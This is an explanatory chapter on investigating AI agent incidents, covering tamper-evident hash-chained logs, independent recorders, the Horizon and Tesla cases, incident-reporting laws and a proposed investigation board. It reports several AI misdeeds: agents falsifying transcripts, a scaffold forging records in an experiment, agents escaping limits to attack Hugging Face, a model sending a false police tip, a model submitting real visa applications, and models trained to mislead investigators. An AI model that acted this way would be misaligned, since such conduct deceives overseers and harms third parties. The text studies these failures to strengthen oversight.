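A *hash chain* links the entries of a log so that changing one affects all the later ones. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents are allowed to do, each entry's hash covers its number, its contents and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

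| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened email from supplier | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent filled in form, account ending 4471 | 7c1e | b20d |
| 3 | Clerk approved payment | b20d | 59fa |

Suppose an insider wants entry 2 to show 8820, the supplier's real account.

1. The insider changes the number. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 now gets e613, which doesn't match the b20d in the log.
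2. The insider replaces b20d with e613. Entry 3 still gives b20d as the previous hash, so the chain breaks there.
3. The insider corrects entry 3 as well, which changes its own hash to 04c8. The chain is now consistent, and nothing inside the log reveals the change.

The company therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere the insider can't reach. If an outside party holds 59fa, a chain that ends in 04c8 must have changed. The outside copy also exposes an insider who deletes entry 3, because the shortened chain ends in b20d. If the company sends out a hash only at midnight, an insider has until then to rewrite the day's entries. Without an outside copy, everyone has to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

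A hash chain with an outside copy proves that nobody altered the entries after the copy was made, but not that the entries were true or that every event was recorded. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by giving a programming agent's scaffold a hash chain and making the scaffold falsify its own record during the run. In 14 runs the scaffold left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

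Agents can also falsify their own transcripts, as some of OpenAI's did, but records can be incomplete without any deceit. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, though all of those records looked orderly.

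### A second record

The remedy is a second recorder that neither the agent nor the scaffold can alter. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at two points the scaffold can't avoid. One part recorded everything that passed between the scaffold and the model, and the other recorded every program that started and every file that changed. A program then compared this record with the scaffold's own. Anything missing from the scaffold's record was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the scaffold's record was an invention or an alteration.

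They also measured how well readers could spot a careful alteration without the outside record.

| Who or what checked the record | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside record | 97% (64 of 66) | No false alarms in 84 |

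The last row comes from a different set of runs, but that difference can't explain so wide a gap. The comparison did report omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, and SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

An outside record has to cover more than the conversation with the model. In one experiment, the scaffold changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw it, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result. Another part of the recorder had stored the test program's own failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed.

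The operator could still rewrite the outside record. Dai and colleagues compared theirs with the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched. A company that rents a hosted model may therefore already have an independent record to check against, if the provider keeps its copies long enough. But a second record only confirms what passed through it. In the supplier payment, it would confirm that the agent received the email but would not reveal that the email was forged.

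Approvals need a second record most of all, because the agent's own software often logs them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent emails a document outside the firm after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The mail gateway shows that the email left, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for it. The logged click is evidence of little more than a log entry made by the chat window. For the supplier payment, a system outside the agent's control should record the exact account number and amount the clerk approved. Otherwise the agent could change the account number after the approval, and the log would still show an approved payment.

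Zhao also warns against inferring too much from a gap in the record. In another version of the case, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost during a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether the permission existed. An investigator should also check the supplier register's own access log before concluding from a transcript that the agent never opened the register.

### The Post Office Horizon case

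In 1999, the UK Post Office began moving its branch accounts to Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and ran. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster in charge of the branch to repay it. Many subpostmasters lost their businesses, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters had almost no access to such evidence.

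In December 2019, the High Court ruled for 555 subpostmasters in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*. It found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

This was mainly a failure of authenticity. Fujitsu stored branch transactions in an audit archive. Before producing extracts for court, its staff checked that the files had not changed and that no numbered messages were missing. Those checks could not show that the subpostmaster had made a given transaction in the archive.

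More detailed logs could sometimes show whether a person or the system had acted. In 2013, a Post Office analyst, Helen Rose, investigated a payment that a subpostmaster appeared to have reversed. Fujitsu's fuller data showed that the system had reversed it automatically after losing its connection. Rose warned that the ordinary data could be misinterpreted in prosecutions.

Fujitsu held those fuller logs, along with a list of known errors in Horizon. The Post Office had to request extracts and pay for any beyond a yearly allowance, and it often relied on its own less detailed data. Subpostmasters had only the reports their branch terminals could print. During the lawsuit, the Post Office resisted disclosing the error list.

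Even the people defending Horizon did not understand it clearly. *Draft Witness Statement of Torstein Olav Godeseth*, a Fujitsu engineer's draft evidence published by the public inquiry into the scandal, still contains a query to Fujitsu about other ways to reach branch data remotely. If a company blames a clerk because of what its software recorded, an investigator should ask for the software's list of known errors and find out who else could write to the log.

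### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Florida crash discussed earlier, Tesla driver George McGee was using Autopilot when he reached for a dropped phone. The April 2019 crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The key evidence was a *collision snapshot*, a package of data that Tesla can turn into a video of what the car detected and what its software did.

| Date | What happened to the snapshot |
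|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | The car sent it to Tesla, whose servers confirmed receipt; the car then marked its own copy for deletion |
| About two months later | A police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him data and described it as corrupted |
| From May 2023 | The plaintiffs asked for crash data; Tesla searched two indexes, didn't find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent it |
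| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | A hacker working with the plaintiffs found the snapshot in a copy of one computer's storage, with confirmation that Tesla had received it |

The police couldn't properly read the computers they had, and Tesla couldn't find the snapshot, which it could have read. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the judge found that Tesla had the data all along and had been negligent, but had not hidden it on purpose. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. According to Law360, a Tesla manager testified at trial that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, though he didn't know how or why.

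Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the recovered video shows the car detecting the parked vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. Tesla argued to the jury that the video showed McGee had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that it showed the car had failed to warn him.

The distances also allow a rough estimate of whether the car could have stopped. At 62 mph, it covered about 91 feet per second and would have needed about 157 feet to stop under hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. If the car had braked fully as soon as it detected the parked vehicle, it could barely have stopped in time, provided that McGee's foot on the accelerator had not overridden the brakes. A driver who first noticed the vehicle at 170 feet and took a second to react could not have stopped in time, but an attentive driver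 might have noticed the end of the road much earlier.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts total compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brought its total to $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported in February. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

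### What the 33% measures

McGee's inattention and the car's failure to brake were probably both but-for causes of the crash. The jury's figures add up to 100 only because the court had to divide the damages, so the verdict is not a finding that Autopilot contributed a third of the crash.

Juries also weigh how badly each party behaved. Suppose two companies sell identical cars that crash in identical ways, but only one company had ignored a warning from its own engineers. Both cars contributed equally to their crashes, but a jury could reasonably assign a larger share of fault to the company that ignored the warning. In the Tesla case, Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted two criticisms of the design: that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that it did too little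 to keep them attentive. Tesla's 33% share of fault doesn't measure how likely it is that fixing either problem would have prevented the crash.

The dispute over the missing data may also have influenced the verdict. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant effect, but Tesla called it irrelevant when asking the judge to set the verdict aside. If the dispute did raise Tesla's share of the blame, part of the 33% is for what the company did after the crash, which can't have contributed to it.

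### Keeping records without exposing everyone in them

The Florida plaintiffs recovered the snapshot five and a half years after the crash, and only because the police had kept the hardware. Their case is a strong argument for keeping records for a long time and letting outsiders obtain them. Such access may be getting harder. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

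There are also good arguments on the other side. Besides the privacy and staff surveillance risks already described, an agent's records may include its instructions. A company can fairly call these a trade secret, and they would help a forger write a more convincing email.

The most difficult problem is that a record can hurt the company that keeps it. US courts can punish a company for losing electronic evidence that it should have preserved for a lawsuit. This duty does not "demand perfection", as the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016). But a company usually can't be punished in this way for a record it never made, so its lawyers may well advise it not to keep logs unless something else requires them.

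Encryption deals with part of the privacy problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every event and lets the owner reveal them one at a time. Because the order of events is verifiable, an investigator can still tell if the owner has withheld some. The company could also split the key with an outside custodian so that neither can read the record alone.

A company can delete old text without breaking a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions taken, so anyone can still check the chain. However, someone could work out a short piece of deleted text from its hash. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the one that matches. The company can prevent this by mixing a long random value into each hash and deleting that value along with the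 text.

Deletion also has to stop when something goes wrong. A *legal hold* is an instruction to preserve everything relevant to a likely dispute, but automatic deletion can easily erase that evidence. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes how AllRide, a self-driving company, did not turn off a setting that erased old email. The judge entered a default judgment against AllRide and two individuals over destroyed evidence. Holds should cover hardware too. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until they know what happened. For an agent, a hold would have to cover the model provider's copies and the saved states of the agent's machine, which often expire first.

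For most companies, the best compromise is probably to keep the detailed record sealed until an incident occurs. Investigators could then read it on a machine the company controls and publish their findings without the underlying emails or instructions. The company should define an incident in advance, for example as any loss above $10,000, and any report of an incident should automatically block deletion of the record.

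The company should not be the only party able to open the record, however. The Post Office was sure that Horizon worked, so it saw dishonest or careless staff rather than an incident to investigate. If a company disciplines a clerk based on its log, the clerk should be able to have the sealed record opened too.

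## Duties to log and report, and the case for an AI investigation board

None of the AI laws described here would have required the company in the supplier payment case to keep its agent's transcript or report its loss. These laws apply mainly to uses of AI that legislators consider high-risk and to developers of the most powerful models.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves a purpose on a list that includes hiring, scoring people's credit and running critical infrastructure. The list also includes monitoring workers' performance but not paying invoices, so software that timed the clerk might count as high-risk even though the agent that copied the forged number would not.

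Four articles deal with logs and incidents:

- *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- *Article 19* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to do the same, and to tell the provider and the authorities immediately about a serious incident.
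- *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident to national authorities. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Such disruptions count as serious incidents, as do death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report within the time limit, and as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule is valuable because quickly fixing a fault can destroy the evidence of it.

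The logging rules are vaguer. Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. That list includes the identities of the people who verified a match, but there is no equivalent requirement to identify a doctor or loan officer who approves a system's output. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, given that the plaintiffs in the Florida Tesla case recovered the crucial data five and a half years after the crash. A draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, would supply some of the missing detail by setting common requirements and a shared way to describe logged events. Companies would not have to follow it unless a law or contract required them to.

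Late standards have also delayed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act partly because the standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It delayed the high-risk rules for the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by those new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the duties to keep logs and report incidents for AI in machinery will come through machinery law instead.

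### The most powerful models

A separate part of the AI Act already applies to developers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These developers have had to track, document and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. A code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, gives the details.

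| Type of incident | First report due after the developer learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should describe the chain of events and the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. Signatories promise to keep the information they gathered for at least five years. These are the best terms for an investigator in any current rules, but the promise to keep information doesn't specify what they should gather.

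### Three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

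The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how high this threshold is. California officials said that the law did not require a report of it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The attack injured nobody. Under the fourth heading, someone would have had to establish that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had risen. Arnold and Llerena point out that establishing this often requires the information that a report is supposed to provide.

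California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Shorter deadlines have limited effect because the clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour limit would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic noticed.

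The reports can also contain very little information. Arnold and Llerena find that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, which isn't enough to test a claim about what caused an incident. Illinois goes further than the others in giving outsiders access, since it will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can establish whether a developer follows its own safety rules, but it is a poor way to find out why an agent took a particular action on a particular occasion.

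Federal rules on preserving evidence are voluntary. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend it in their guidance, and the White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, the task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

### When a court presumes the cause

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

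Someone hurt by an AI system rarely has the evidence to prove this. The directive helps in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
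- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. This partly reverses the incentive that American lawyers have to advise against keeping logs. A European manufacturer that keeps no logs has none to disclose, but it will struggle to rebut a presumption.

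Because a presumption only determines who loses the case when the evidence is insufficient, an investigator shouldn't cite a judgment that rests on one as evidence that a defect caused the harm. The directive also does not divide the cause between a machine and a third party. If a doctor and a defective program both miss a tumour, the patient can recover in full from the manufacturer, which may then make a claim against the doctor. A court can reduce the compensation only if the patient was also at fault.

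The directive would not help the company in the supplier payment case. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. A business that lost $80,000 would have to rely on its contract with whoever sold it the agent.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published on 18 September 2026, reviews the state and EU rules and makes seven recommendations:

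1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of establishing whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out *safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

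Near misses can be informative because nobody was hurt. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. It couldn't load the copy, found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them. The incident did almost no harm, but a company running agents that fill in forms would want to know that an agent may look for the real form if it can't load a practice copy.

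The fifth recommendation probably matters most to an investigator. A general duty to preserve evidence lets the company under investigation choose what to keep, so it can easily comply and still lose the evidence investigators need. For example, OpenAI kept its research model after July, but in a form that nobody could query. A useful rule would name the items to keep, such as a model that investigators can run and the screen the approver saw. Developers would object, with some reason, to the cost of saving everything for every run, so the rule could require the more expensive items only for irreversible actions.

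Identifying an AI agent's operator can be hard. When Transluce reported on what may be agents searching old newspapers, it had to list their operator as unknown. Websites could ask agents to sign their requests with a key registered to the operator, but an agent that has escaped its limits may not sign them, or may use a stolen login. In those cases, a log of everything that left the operator's network is better evidence. A victim who knows the time and address of a request could have it checked if someone can require each likely operator to search its log.

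### The argument for a standing board

GovAI's third recommendation raises the question of who would investigate. One answer is a permanent public board on the model of the NTSB, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. A company that investigates itself has a conflict of interest.
2. What one company learns from an incident would help others to prevent one.
3. Investigators need the power to compel evidence.
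4. People are more candid with investigators who look for causes and leave blame to others.

If all four are true, companies' own inquiries are inadequate because of the first, and voluntary outside inquiries are inadequate because of the third. Lawsuits can compel evidence, but they focus on who is to blame.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) defend the first premise in Fortune, arguing that the public knew about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. That slightly understates what victims can find out, since Hugging Face itself detected the attack, but the conflict of interest is real. A more practical worry is that few people outside the companies have the skill to investigate such incidents. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, down from 445 in the 2024 fiscal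 year, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. An AI board would have to compete for engineers with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

Accident boards already deal with a similar shortage of expertise by using the manufacturer's experts for the facts but not for the analysis. Arnold and Llerena suggest using outside auditors to gather facts, and the METR and Redwood inquiry shows how much three visitors can learn in six days if a company cooperates. Scarce expertise gives a board good reason to take few cases, but little reason to leave those cases to the company involved.

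The second premise is, if anything, truer of AI than of aviation. Thousands of offices can run the same version of the same agent, so if it trusts emails about changed bank accounts in one office, it probably does in the others too. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Leading developers have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use it.

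But models change much faster than aircraft. The NTSB took 25 months to report on the first BlueCruise crash, and in that time an AI developer may replace its best model several times. Findings about one model's behavior would often arrive too late. Findings about the conditions it was used in would stay useful longer, because a 20-second quota or a missing channel for raising an alarm is just as dangerous with next year's model. A board could also publish facts and urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB does.

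Several cases support the third premise. Ford had to decrypt its own cars' data for the NTSB, and the Post Office resisted disclosing Horizon's known errors. Rep. Greg Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs of its July incident. Companies reply that a board would see their trade secrets, such as a model's weights and instructions. This is a better argument against publishing such material than against letting investigators examine it on the company's own machines. The security risk is harder to dismiss. A board that collected accounts of how agents break into networks would attract thieves, so it should copy as little as possible.

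The fourth premise has the least support. A candid report can show what engineers knew and when, which Hoefer points out is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Victims have the opposite fear, that protecting reports would hide evidence from them. The American compromise keeps only the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. That is fair to victims, but companies are usually afraid of the facts. If staff saw a warning and let a test continue, a jury would have little need for a board's opinion of it. One of the BlueCruise drivers declined an interview even though the NTSB doesn't assign blame.

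Aviation offers a more promising precedent for minor events. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, receives confidential reports from pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. The pilots' protection excludes accidents and crimes, so it is evidence that a safe harbour can work for near misses, but not after a disaster. GovAI's proposal to trial such arrangements is reasonable given this limited evidence.

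### How far the comparison with crashes holds

Unlike plane crashes, incidents with AI agents are often common, minor and easy to miss. Arnold and Llerena, who favour a federal investigator with power to compel evidence, concede that the July breach was less severe than a plane crash, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). Matias and Zhang add that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and that training can reward models for misleading investigators, a problem that does not arise with aircraft wreckage.

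Some of these differences strengthen the case for a board. The public can't rely on hearing about incidents if they can go unnoticed for two months. Investigators also need records from outside the developer's control, since a model may mislead them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also argues that severity should be judged by what could happen, and puts frontier AI in the same class as nuclear power and aviation because of the extreme risks to national security.

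The number of incidents is a more serious difficulty. No board could investigate every forged invoice that an agent accepts, though it could examine a sample, much as the NTSB investigates only the more significant road crashes. So the case for a board is strong for a small number of serious incidents and revealing near misses, mostly at large developers, but weak for everyday failures. Companies like the one in the supplier payment example will have to investigate everyday failures themselves, or leave them to insurers and courts.

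The United States has already tried such a board for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its email service, which suggests that such a body can bluntly criticize a powerful company. But it had no power to compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks. A new board would need subpoena power and some protection from being shut down during an investigation.

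### Proposals in Washington

Several bills in Congress would set up part of such a system:

| Proposal | What it would do about incidents |
|---|---|
| Bipartisan bill, November 2026 | Create a review board for cybersecurity and AI |
| Bipartisan "kill switch" bill | Require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights |
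| Senator Mark Warner's bill, July 2026 | Create an AI Risk Board and a voluntary system for reporting incidents to NIST |
| House Republican bill, June 2026 | Require developers to report serious incidents to the federal government |

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the first bill, which comes closest to creating a standing board. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), Warner's board would design tests of dangerous capabilities and recommend good practice, but despite its name it would not investigate. Some of its members would come from AI developers. The kill switch bill does more for evidence, and Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI among its supporters. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces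 Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes the fourth bill. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Sharing information about AI incidents has wider support than creating an investigation board. In a July letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 15 signatories asked the president for an investigation of the OpenAI breach with independent auditors, which would be a single inquiry rather than a standing board. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) names the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's AI institute among the backers of a national incident database. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, wants timely warnings to reach the right people (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response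 for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026), an aim a company can endorse without giving investigators access.

Individual senators have meanwhile taken up some of the work. TechSpot reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's response to the breach, and that Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked the company about restrictions on independent investigators. Congress can compel answers, but its hearings usually assign blame. The main obstacle to a board with legal powers is the White House. Smalley (2026) calls its opposition to regulating AI "steadfast" in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Still, seven of the 26 founding members of the new AI safety caucus are Republicans.
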